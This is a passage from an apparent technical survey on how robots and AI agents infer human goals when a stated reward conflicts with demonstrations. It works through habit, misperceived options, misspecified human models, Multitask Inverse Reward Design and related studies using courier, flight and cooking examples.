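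Repeated demonstrations help show whether the goal or the demonstration is at fault. A person who picks almost at random among three routes will take the river path on all five of five trips about once in 243 tries, so such a run suggests something more systematic than carelessness. But the robot can't use this evidence unless it has another explanation to compare with carelessness, and in the river example every candidate it has is about equally bad.

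The obvious remedy is to give the robot more features. Bobu and colleagues propose, as future work, switching to a richer set of candidates when confidence is very low for all of them. But they note that the richer the set, the more likely it is that some candidate fits any given input, so the robot will treat a slip as deliberate. Ruling out all the wrong explanations takes many varied demonstrations.

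High confidence can also be misleading. In another test, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their movements also happened to avoid the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

A badly designed feature can also lower β, even when neither the people giving demonstrations nor their goal is at fault. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it at every moment, so the ideal motion was to drop the cup to table height at once and then slide it along. People naturally lowered the cup gradually, and the robot interpreted their movements as noisy. It needed all 12 demonstrations to work out what they were trying to do.

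### The habit calculation

Estimating β does not protect against habits, because "time and lawn" explains every habitual trip along route B well, and the robot becomes more confident as it becomes more mistaken. To avoid this, the robot has to include habit among the explanations it considers.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the owner takes route B from habit whatever her reward is. Otherwise she chooses between routes A and B by the Boltzmann formula. For a candidate reward r, the probability of n trips along route B in a row is

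P(n trips | r) = 0.2 + 0.8 × P(B | r)ⁿ

With β = 1, P(B | r) is about 95% for "time and lawn" and about 5% for "time only". The table shows the odds in favour of "time and lawn", starting from even odds.

| Trips along route B | No habit, β = 1 | 20% chance of habit, β = 1 | 20% chance of habit, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 2 | 403 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
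| 10 | about 10¹³ to 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 50 | about 10⁶⁵ to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

The odds in favor of "time and lawn" cannot exceed 5 to 1, however many demonstrations the robot sees. The probability of the trips is at most 1 under "time and lawn" and at least 0.2 under "time only", because there is a 20% chance that the owner would make them out of habit anyway. So the robot can never be more than about 83% sure that the owner cares about the lawn. If the chance of habit were 1%, the limit would be 100 to 1.

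At β = 1 the odds peak after two trips and then fall, because an owner who cares about the lawn but is only moderately careful should slip about once in 20 trips. Fifty trips without a slip look more like habit than choice, and habit is not evidence of whether the owner cares about the lawn.

If the owner wrote "time only" for the street with the lawn, one trip along route B was enough to tie with the stated reward when β was 1 for both signals. With a 20% chance of habit, the trips can shift the odds by a factor of 5 at most, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 or better in favour of speed however many trips she makes. If she wrote it for a street without a lawn, the trips have nothing to overturn and the limit of 83% applies.

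Getting past the limit requires seeing her act in other circumstances. If she makes a similar detour on a second street, and her habits on the two streets are independent, the limit rises to 25 to 1. A hundred more trips along the first street would not raise it. The second street would not raise it either if she has one general habit, such as always staying on the pavement.

The 20% is an engineer's guess, and the model of habit is crude. It unrealistically assumes that a person with the habit never departs from it, so one trip across the lawn would rule out habit and make nine trips along route B overwhelming evidence again. But the limit doesn't depend on these details. Repeating a behaviour can't rule out a cause unrelated to the reward that would produce the same behaviour.

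### Wrong assumptions about the person's options

A person may also choose carefully, but from different options than the robot thinks she had. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts. They sort the robot's errors about a person's options into five classes, based on whether the robot leaves out options she had, includes options she didn't have, or both, and whether the best option across the real and assumed lists was available to her.

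For each class, they ran 24 simulations in small grid worlds with randomly chosen lists of options. The simulated person always picked the best option she had. The table gives the average regret, here meaning the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right list.

| Class | Was the best option open to her? | Robot's list compared with her real one | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
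| A1 | Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds some | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves some out and adds some | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds some | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Leaves some out and adds some | 2.059 |

If the person could choose the best option, the robot's errors about her options did very little harm on average. The figures for A1 and A2 are equal and opposite, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. The person makes the same choice whichever of the two lists of options is the real one, so swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain. A gain is possible because a wrong list can happen to make the robot more confident in the true reward. The losses and gains cancel out if errors in the two directions are equally likely, but not if the robot always errs in one direction.

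In class B3, a robot can learn the opposite of the truth. This happens when the person's choice, though the best she had, is the worst option on the robot's list. The worst single case in B3 had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 in class B2.

In the courier example, suppose the owner wants only speed, but builders have fenced off the lawn, leaving route B and a 12-minute ring road. The courier takes route B, the quicker of the two. The robot doesn't know about the fence or the ring road, so it thinks she chose the 5-minute route B over a 2-minute route across the lawn. At β = 1, a reward that adds a point for every minute makes this choice 20 times as likely as "time only" does, so the robot concludes that she likes long trips.

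If the robot had known about the ring road, but still not about the fence, its list would have contained a slower option that she turned down. Her choice would then have been 52 times as likely under "time only" as under a liking for long trips. Examples like this support the advice of Freedman and colleagues to err on the side of a long list. But adding the ring road wouldn't fully correct the robot's conclusion. It would still think "time and lawn" 20 times as likely as "time only", because it believes she could have crossed the lawn.

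A robot that follows the advice and assumes a long list of options will also find more contradictions with the stated goal, because adding options can widen the gap that marks a contradiction but never narrow it. Some of these contradictions will come from options the person never had. It makes sense for the robot to check that the better option was open to her before using a contradiction to change the goal.

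It is easy to tell that the robot's list is wrong when the person does something that isn't on it. In that case, Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on some safe default behaviour. Most of their tests used random lists instead of the ones that real habits of attention would produce.

### How much a wrong model of the person matters

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so an engineer needs to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

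The discouraging result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the robot's model in every state, and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones demonstrated. Yet the robot's estimate of her reward is off by more than 70% of the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards.

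The proof gives this person a bias at exactly the actions the robot recorded. In Hong and colleagues' illustration, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the robot has seen just one. If the person's reward parameter is below 0.001, she gives a narrow band around that number a billion times its normal weight. If the band is narrow enough, her overall behaviour hardly changes, but the only action the robot has seen comes from inside the band, and its model of her doesn't include the band. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely in practice, because her bias would have to match the data set exactly.

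The encouraging result needs an extra assumption. The logarithm of the probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameters, has to curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter makes an action less popular, raising it further can't make the action popular again. If both the real person and the model meet this condition, then

average of ‖r̂ − r\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

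Here r̂ and r\* are the parameters of the inferred and true rewards. The left-hand average is over the demonstrations the person might give, and the right-hand one is over the states she visits. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the upper bound on the squared error in the reward.

The slope can be steep, which weakens the guarantee. When a person misjudges how the world responds to her actions, the limit on the divergence grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This term equals 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

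A habit breaks the condition completely, because someone who takes route B whatever her lawn penalty has a flat curve. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

Their experiments tested biases that people have. In three grid worlds, where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, some simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. In a simulated moon landing, some underestimated the power they needed and others were still learning to fly. In every case, a small error in the model of the person led to a small error in the inferred reward.

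They also collected landings from ten real people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these landings, then gradually changed the robot's model of the pilot from a near-perfect one to this policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and the policy represented an average of the ten people.

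Skalse and Abate found that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. Their test is harder than that of Hong and colleagues because it asks which errors a model can tolerate whatever the true reward is. Hong and colleagues exclude awkward demonstrators by assumption and average over the data. They also assume that the demonstrations would identify a single reward if the model were right, which sets aside the ambiguity that makes conflicts with a stated goal so hard to resolve. The two conclusions are compatible, and Hong and colleagues' more optimistic one applies when an engineer has good reason to think that the demonstrator's behaviour changes smoothly with what she wants.

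### A bias that more demonstrations don't remove

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how much a consistent bias can cost a robot that chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates. If the expert follows the true reward, the robot's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the number of demonstrations. They then consider an expert who acts on a slightly different reward from the true one:

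loss ≲ (a term that shrinks with more demonstrations) + ε

Here ε is the true reward the expert loses to her bias in the environment where that loss is largest, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". As demonstrations accumulate, the robot gets closer to the reward the expert acts on, so it ends up about as good as the expert and no better.

Suppose the owner's real lawn penalty is 2, but she walks as if it were 4, perhaps because a neighbour once shouted at her. On the street with the lawn, route A is worth −4 to her and route B −5, yet she takes route B. If the robot sees her on enough streets, it will learn a penalty of about 4, and more demonstrations will only make it more certain of that estimate. It will then lose the same point on every delivery.

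The same result applies to a robot that assumes the wrong β, since that amounts to rescaling the person's rewards. The limit on ε grows with the square of the relative error in β, so the limit for a 10% error is a hundredth of the limit for a 100% error.

Choosing the environments well doesn't remove the bias either. In one test with random mazes, a robot that chose the most informative mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100. With a biased expert, the robot would still learn a biased reward, but from fewer demonstrations.

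The result for biased experts is purely theoretical, as the main experiments used an expert who followed the true reward exactly. It also assumes that a single reward, close to the true one, explains everything the expert does in every environment, which excludes a habit confined to one street. So the theorem covers a fairly mild kind of systematic error, and even this error never averages out.

A stated reward can reveal a bias that the demonstrations alone can't, as long as the same bias didn't affect the reward. If the owner writes down a lawn penalty of 2 but walks as if it were 4, the disagreement is the only sign that something is wrong, because her demonstrations are consistent with each other.

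### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

All these corrections require the engineer to know something about the person, such as how often she acts from habit or which routes she knew about. The robot can't learn this from her behaviour because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, for any reward there is a planner that makes it fit everything she does.

Their proof that simplicity doesn't help starts from the shortest complete description of what the person does. A few extra lines turn that description into a planner and a reward that together reproduce her behaviour perfectly. One such pair is a planner that ignores its reward and follows the description, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a perfectly greedy planner, with a reward of 1 for each thing the person actually does. A third is a planner that always does the worst thing possible, with the negative of that reward.

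Under the first pair, the courier's owner wants nothing; under the second, she has never made a mistake; and under the third, everything she does is a mistake. Each of these pairs is about as short as any pair that fits, so a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases and reward separately.

The results of practical attempts to learn people's biases are consistent with the theory. Hong and colleagues cite Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan (2019), who tried to learn biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. But knowing the type of bias can help a great deal. Hong and colleagues also cite Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who showed that a robot that knows how a person is irrational can learn more from her than from a perfect expert.

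In principle, the argument still applies to a stated reward, since someone could always claim that the owner writes the opposite of what she wants. But stating a reward helps in practice, because inverse reward design makes fairly modest assumptions about the people who write rewards.

Suppose three explanations fit the owner's trips along route B equally well. She minds the lawn, she wants speed but walks from habit, or she enjoys long trips. She could write "time only", "time and lawn" or "the longer the better", with β = 1. This is how likely each version of her is to write "time only":

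| Explanation of her trips | Written for a street without a lawn | Written for the street with the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Minds the lawn | 49% | 2.4% |
| Wants speed, walks from habit | 49% | 91% |
| Enjoys long trips | 4.5% | 2.4% |

The stated reward makes the strange explanation, a love of long trips, about 11 times less likely relative to the other two. It can't separate those two, which are the ones an engineer would worry about. It was written for a street without a lawn, so leaving lawns out is no evidence either way.

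A reward written for the street with the lawn also breaks that tie, strongly favouring speed and habit. If the owner minded the lawn, she could have written either of the two rewards that keep the robot off it, but she wrote the one that doesn't. This inference is only as reliable as the assumption that she was thinking about the lawn when she wrote the reward, and neither her trips nor the words "time only" can confirm that.

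## When the two sources cannot both be explained

An engineer who knows which source to distrust can lower its β and still multiply the two likelihoods. Often nobody knows, as with Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but keeps eating cake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to fall back on a wider range of possible goals, act sensibly given that range, and learn more before deciding whether her words or her choices are misleading.

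### Why multiplying breaks down

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct if the models behind them are correct. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) simulates two reports that each give a claim an 80% probability, based on independent evidence of known reliability. The correct combined probability is 94%, whereas averaging gives 80%.

If one of the models is wrong, every candidate reward may fit at least one source very badly. The product is then tiny for all of them, and rescaling it to sum to 1 can produce what Krasheninnikov and colleagues call "garbage". For example, suppose that Alice could also want pasta, which she has neither mentioned nor chosen, and that the three meals start out equally likely.

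| Alice's favourite | Probability from her words | Probability from her choices | Multiplied and rescaled | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 98.999% | 0.001% | 8.3% | 49.5% |
| Cake | 0.001% | 98.999% | 8.3% | 49.5% |
| Pasta | 1% | 1% | 83.5% | 1% |

Multiplying makes the robot fairly confident about pasta, because every other meal is almost impossible according to at least one source. Before rescaling, the three products add up to about 0.0001, compared with 0.98 if both sources had favoured toast. Rescaling discards this low total, which is a sign that the sources conflict.

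The posterior can also show no sign that the sources conflict. Suppose two sources put the courier owner's lawn penalty at 0 and at 10, and the robot assumes that each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The product is a normal distribution centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, the same distribution the robot would get if both sources had put the penalty at 5.

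Statisticians often handle this with heavy-tailed distributions, which allow for an occasional large error. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, replaces normal priors with heavy-tailed ones that give similar results when nothing conflicts. If both of the courier's sources have heavy-tailed (Cauchy) errors, the posterior has one peak near 0 and another near 10, each nearly seven times as high as the density at the midpoint. If only the source that gave 0 has heavy tails, the posterior peaks at about 9.8, so the robot nearly ignores that source. Gagnon puts the heavy tails on the priors because he assumes that the data can be trusted, but in Alice's case nobody knows which source to trust.

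The last column of the table averages the probabilities, which at least preserves the disagreement. *bayprior* (2026) describes software that can combine experts' beliefs this way or with a geometric mean, which would still give pasta 61%. The paper warns that when experts' beliefs barely overlap, combining them may hide a real disagreement, which the analyst should report separately.

Averaging the probabilities can't make a goal likely if both sources give it a low probability. If Alice's words and choices are each partly right about her goal, the robot also needs to consider goals that neither source suggests.

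### The flight neither source chose

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that books flights. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which implies weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she has usually preferred cheap flights, which implies weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Four flights are available.

| Flight | Score from her words | Score from her past choices | Score with the average weights (−5, −5) |
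|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 |

Alice's words favour the last flight, and her past choices favour the first. Averaging the two sets of weights favours the $2 flight, which neither source does. That may well be a decent compromise, but an assistant with only the average weights would book it without noticing the conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should give some probability to rewards that favour each of the four flights, and then check with her.

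### Planning that keeps options open

Whether a distribution over goals is good depends on how the robot will use it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that the robot maximises expected reward and can learn more about the reward while it acts. Learning everything first would be impractical, since a household robot shouldn't need to know how people want their walls painted before it bakes them a cake.

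A robot that maximises expected reward ignores its uncertainty about the reward only if it will never learn more. If it might learn more, it has a reason to avoid irreversible steps that it might later regret. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) shows this mathematically for an agent that learns its true reward partway through a task. The value of its actions before then depends on a trade-off between the average reward it collects and its remaining ability to pursue whichever reward turns out to be true.

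Krasheninnikov and colleagues plan in this way by adapting attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019). For each action a in state s, the robot works out how much each candidate reward would lose compared with doing nothing:

impact(s, a) = average over candidate rewards r of max(Q_r(s, nothing) − Q_r(s, a), 0)

Q_r(s, a) is the total reward under r if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. The robot chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − λ × impact(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward and λ is the weight on keeping options open. Turner and colleagues subtract the impact from the reward itself, which discourages any plan that has an impact at some point. In the adapted version, the penalty applies only when the robot picks its next action, so it can start on such a plan and stop just before the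 step it can't undo.

Suppose a robot has one piece of dough, which can become a cake or avocado toast. It considers two reward functions equally likely, one that gives 1 for cake only and one that gives 1 for toast only. If we ignore discounting and set λ to 1, baking the cake has an expected reward of 0.5 and an impact of 0.5, for a score of 0. Waiting has the same expected reward and no impact, for a score of 0.5, so the robot waits. If the robot had averaged the two rewards into one that gives 0.5 for either food, baking would have no impact and the robot would start baking.

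### Four properties of a good combination

Krasheninnikov and colleagues identify four properties that the combined distribution should have. The first is that it should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other. If each source has a small chance of getting any given weight wrong, independently of the other, then where they differ, one of them is probably right. For the flights, this property adds the weights (−1, −1) and (−9, −9). If the sources disagree about n features, there are 2ⁿ such rewards.

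The distribution should also cover intermediate trade-offs, because the true exchange rate between dollars and hours may lie between the two that the sources imply. This matters most for a robot that will ask questions, since it can't learn an answer it has given zero probability.

The third property is informativeness. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should mostly lead to it as well. Suppose the $1 and $9 flights include a checked bag and the two in between don't. Neither reward depends on bags, but both lead to a flight with one. In the strong version, every reward in the distribution must also lead to a flight with a bag. The medium version requires agreement only if the two sources lead to the same behaviour in every respect, and the weak version only if all the mixed rewards also lead to that same behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use an abstract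 case like the one with the bags to show that averaging the weights fails the strong version.

Informativeness is useful because a robot that keeps every option open may never do anything. If both sources indicate that it should wash dishes with soap, it needn't ask about soap. But both sources can agree on something bad, and the more the robot relies on their agreement, the less likely it is to find out.

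The last property is balance, meaning that the two sources' behaviours should come up about equally often in the distribution, however large the numbers in each reward are. Suppose the courier has "time only" and a reward that subtracts 60 for crossing the lawn, and averages their weights in a random proportion, with every proportion equally likely. The average penalty exceeds 3 in 95% of cases, so the robot nearly always takes route B, only because 60 is large.

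### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of weights. Like inverse reward design, it judges a reward by the behaviour it produces, but it treats the two rewards as if they described two different tasks. To draw one sample from the combined distribution, the robot

1. draws a mixing weight b between 0 and 1,
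2. simulates a batch of trajectories, each with probability b of following the first reward and probability 1 − b of following the second,
3. uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole batch.

It repeats this until it has enough samples. In the courier example, suppose the two rewards are "time only" and "time and lawn", β is 1, and the weight on time stays at −1.

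| Share of trips simulated under "time only" | Trips along route A | Lawn penalty that explains the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 80% | 77% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 3 |
| 20% | 23% | 4.2 |
| 0% | 5% | 6 |

MIRD recovers the original rewards at the extremes and gives intermediate penalties in between, so the penalties range from 0 to 6. Raising the lawn penalty in the second reward to 60 would barely change the balance between the two rewards, because the robot would still take route B on almost all simulated trips under that reward.

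The inference step finds a reward whose feature expectations match those of the batch. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use this to prove that the behaviour under any sampled reward is a weighted average of the behaviours under the two original rewards. So the worst true return from following any sampled reward equals the true return from following the worse of the two original rewards. They call this the best possible guarantee for a combined distribution.

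The guarantee covers a robot that follows one sampled reward in the environment where it ran the simulations, with the same level of randomness as in the inference, but not one that maximises the average of the samples. The guarantee is also less reassuring than it sounds. In the flight example, choosing between the $1 and $9 flights by tossing a coin scores −50 on average under either of Alice's two rewards. The $2 flight, which the simple average picks, scores −47 under one and −23 under the other, so it beats the coin toss whichever reward is right. MIRD's caution helps only if Alice cares about something that neither reward includes, such as the checked bag.

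The flight example also shows how the inferred weights can go wrong. Suppose a batch contains the $1 and $9 flights in equal numbers. A reward that explains this batch must rank both above the two flights in between. If the only features are dollars and hours, the only such rewards treat higher prices and longer journeys as good. This does no harm among these four flights, because the behaviour is still a mixture of two flights that Alice's own signals support. But if an airline added a 12-hour flight for $12, the robot would book it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that a robot moving to a new environment needs a distribution that contains the true reward, not just one that reproduces the right behaviour in the old environment.

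### Covering the truth or being informative

A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates trajectories from all the mixed rewards as well as the two originals. In the flight example, this adds trips on the $2 flight, which the weights (−1, −1) and (−9, −9) both favour. A batch of trips on both the $2 and $9 flights is best explained by a reward that favours the $6 flight, so the inferred reward can now favour any of the four flights.

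Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler methods. One adds the two rewards. Another, labelled "normal" below, assumes that each reward equals the true one plus normally distributed noise. A third averages the two original rewards in random proportions, a fourth does the same with all the mixed rewards, and a fifth picks one of the mixed rewards at random.

| Method | Informative | Includes the mixed rewards | Covers intermediate trade-offs | Balanced |
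|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards | Medium | No | No | No |
| Normal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average the two originals | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Average the mixed rewards | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Pick a mixed reward | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method has every property, because the "informative" and "mixed rewards" columns necessarily conflict. A method that includes the mixed rewards must allow for behaviour that neither source would produce, and a strongly informative method cannot do so wherever the sources agree. Averaging the two original rewards covers all four flights, but with more than two features, changing the single proportion shifts every trade-off at once, so some combinations never occur.

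### The Cooking experiments

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then tested the seven methods in Cooking, a small simulated kitchen. A robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. It can't reverse any of these steps. The robot used the option-preserving planner with each method's distribution over rewards, and they checked every result over five random seeds.

In one set-up, the first reward gave 3 points for cake and 0 for toast, the second gave 0 for cake and 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. A mixed reward can combine the two zeros, which leaves pasta as the best meal. With the four methods that include such rewards, the robot left the flour unused. With MIRD and with averages of the two original rewards, it made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but not pasta. With the two rewards added together, it made a cake or toast.

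Whether the robot was right to leave the flour alone depends on what went wrong with the sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues grade its behaviour by two standards. If each source may have individual weights wrong, the robot should keep the flour. If the robot should trust what the sources agree on, that pasta isn't the best meal, it should make dough. So the experiment shows that the methods behave as the theory predicts, but it can't show which behaviour Alice would prefer.

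In another test, both sources favoured cake. The researchers wrote one reward by hand, and the robot inferred the other from the state of the kitchen, which already contained a cake. With six of the methods, the robot baked another cake. With the normal method it didn't, because its estimate of the value of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so there was about a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake. The noise levels are fixed in advance, so the standard deviation is the same whether or not the sources agree.

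The test of balance comes closest to an ordinary contradiction. One reward gave 1 point for toast, and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 points for cake. The robot was supposed to make dough and stop. When the two rewards were added together, it always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favour the larger reward, and MIRD did slightly better than MIRD-IF. Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain that two of the four mixed rewards favour toast and only one favours cake. With both versions of MIRD, the robot sometimes did nothing, because a batch that contained only toast could produce a reward that penalised dough.

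These are clear demonstrations on a very small scale. The researchers wrote nearly all the rewards by hand, no person gave any feedback, and the paper doesn't measure how much reward the robot loses by following a given method. The paper recommends MIRD when the robot has to act on the distribution and MIRD-IF when it matters more to include the true reward. It finds that picking a mixed reward at random also works well if the robot only has to keep its options open.

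### Demonstrations as direct input

MIRD takes two rewards as input, so an engineer has to turn a demonstration into a reward first, which loses any uncertainty about that reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a policy learned by imitation could replace one of the rewards, but they didn't try it. In the courier example, the second step would then mix trips simulated under "time only" with trips copied from the owner's walks along route B.

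The number of walks would then stop mattering, because cloning one walk gives much the same policy as cloning ten. When likelihoods are multiplied, enough demonstrations overturn the stated reward. In MIRD, the balance between the sources depends only on the distribution the engineer chooses for the mixing weight. If she thinks the stated reward deserves four times as much trust as the demonstrations, she can choose a distribution that gives it an average weight of 80%. This keeps the robot from mistaking a habit for a strong preference, but it also means an owner can't override the stated reward by demonstrating the same thing consistently.

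Simulating a reward outside the environment it was written for can also create a conflict. MIRD assumes that each reward produces nearly optimal behaviour for its own task in the environment where the robot runs the simulations. But an owner who wrote "time only" for a street without a lawn never approved of route A. If the robot simulates her reward on the street with the lawn, it will find a conflict with her demonstration that it would not find with inverse reward design.

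The method is also hard to scale. Each sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect to take too much computation to be practical in realistic environments. They also left for later work testing a robot that asks questions to find the true reward.

### Later work

Theory supports combining sources that are incomplete but correct. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone, if the sources are ambiguous in different ways. It adds that most sources seem to be ambiguous in similar ways within one environment, so data from several environments may help more. These results cover only the limits of correct data, so they don't help when one source is misleading.

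Most methods for larger problems, such as the one by Baur and colleagues, have gone back to multiplying the likelihoods of the two sources. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* criticises Krasheninnikov and colleagues' approach for requiring heavy computation and for working only with linear rewards in environments small enough to list every state. Its own method trains a neural network on rankings that place good demonstrations above the robot's own behaviour and bad ones below it, and treats each set of rankings as independent evidence. The tests used synthetic feedback generated from a single true reward, so the sources conflicted only by chance.

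The ranking method provides a possible warning sign. The paper proves that if the training loss falls below ln 2, about 0.69, the learned reward agrees with every ranking. Two opposite answers about the same pair of trajectories would keep the loss at 1.39 or higher however long training ran. An engineer who saw the loss get stuck would know that something didn't fit, though too simple a network could also cause this.

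Some conflicts arise because the robot misjudges whether a person is demonstrating in order to teach or just doing the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Milli and Dragan (2020), who found that a robot does worse if it wrongly assumes that the person is teaching than if it wrongly assumes that she isn't. If the courier's owner was just walking home along route B, a robot that treats her route as a lesson will find a conflict she never intended.

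Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine spoken and physical corrections by estimating how much to trust the words each time. A language model reads what the person said, together with a description of how she moved the robot. For each feature, it proposes a change μ in the weight and gives a confidence score, which the method converts into a variance σ². If ΔΦ is the change in the feature caused by the physical correction, and Λ is how firmly the robot holds its current weight, then

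new weight = old weight + (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

Suppose a driver says to stay away from a traffic cone but steers towards it, so μ = 2 and ΔΦ = −1, with Λ = 1. If the language model is confident (σ² = 0.25), the weight on keeping away from cones rises by 1.4. If it is unsure (σ² = 4), the weight falls by 0.4. The steering alone would lower the weight by 1.

Something like this happened in Abi Nader and colleagues' studies when a participant told the robot to stay away from an obstacle while mistakenly moving it closer. The movement alone would have led to the wrong conclusion, but the combined update avoided it. In a driving simulator with 15 non-expert users, the combined method also learned weights with significantly lower error than either source alone. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not formally test contradictory inputs. The confidence score measures how precisely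 the words specify a change, not whether the person meant them. Alice's request for toast is clear, so a method like this would favour toast no matter how much cake she ate.

Economists have long faced a version of Alice's problem, because people's survey answers often differ from what they later buy. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) models survey answers and actual choices with two separate functions, which may differ because people misperceive their options or misreport their intentions. The two functions are linked only by characteristics of the person that she knows and the analyst doesn't. The analyst can therefore learn about those characteristics from her answers, even when they are a biased forecast of what she will do. Alice's request for toast might show that she cares about health without showing that she will choose toast.

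Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent saw only a person's choices, another saw only her instructions, and both predicted her next 13 choices. The agent that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, and the one that saw the instructions was right 71% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the two predictions differed in 25% of cases.

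Each problem had only two options, so when the two predictions conflicted, one of them had to be right. For the overall gap to be 3 points, the prediction based on past choices must have been right in about 56% of the conflicts and the one based on instructions in about 44%. When the predictions agreed, they were right about 80% of the time. Neither source therefore deserved much confidence when they conflicted, which supports falling back on a wider range of goals instead of choosing one source.

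When the two sources conflicted, an agent that received both had to follow one of them, and the choice depended on the model. Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. The participants were little help in choosing a source. When one of the two agents was better, 56% of participants picked it to act for them, which is not significantly different from chance.

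Ellis and Huang judged both agents by what people went on to choose. That was reasonable for lotteries, but in Alice's case it assumes that if she eats cake again tomorrow, cake was what she wanted. They note that evaluation becomes harder when impatience or a wish to look good makes people's words and choices diverge, since their true preferences may then be unclear.

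## Written instructions paired with contrary actions or examples

People usually give a machine its goal as a sentence rather than a reward function, as Ellis and Huang's participants did. A sentence is harder to use as evidence than a written reward because a robot can't run it in the design environment and see what behaviour it produces. Jeon and colleagues' framework treats an utterance as another choice the person makes, but the robot still needs the probability that a person with a given goal would say those words.

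### A language model as the likelihood

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, took that probability from a language model. In their maze of locked doors and coloured keys, a person wants one of four gems and a robot helps her reach it. An observer watches both and tries to work out which gem she wants. The observer assumes that the episode came about in four steps:

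1. The pair has a goal g, and each gem is equally likely.
2. A planner works out a joint plan π for reaching g, and both partners follow it with Boltzmann noise.
3. The person picks out the important steps that the plan gives to the robot, such as unlocking a door. If there are any, she mentions them 95% of the time.
4. A language model (a version of GPT-3) puts those steps into words.

The observer uses the last step in reverse. GPT-3 sees seven examples of steps paired with requests, then gives the probability of the sentence that the person actually said. The posterior is

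P(g | u, a₁, …, a_t) ∝ P(g) × P(u | π_g) × P(a₁ | π_g) × … × P(a_t | π_g)

where u is the sentence and the a's are the actions of both partners. This is the familiar product of likelihoods, with a sentence in place of the written reward.

In one episode, the person can walk straight to the green gem, but a red door and a blue door block the way to the other three. She asks the robot to unlock the blue door. She could get the green gem without help, and the red gem is nearer the red door, so her request suggests she wants the yellow or blue gem. The actions that follow narrow it down to one.

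Ying and colleagues built 20 such episodes and showed them to 120 people. Half saw both the instruction and the actions, and half saw only the actions. At several points in each episode, people marked the gems they thought likely. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true gem.

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, instruction and actions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
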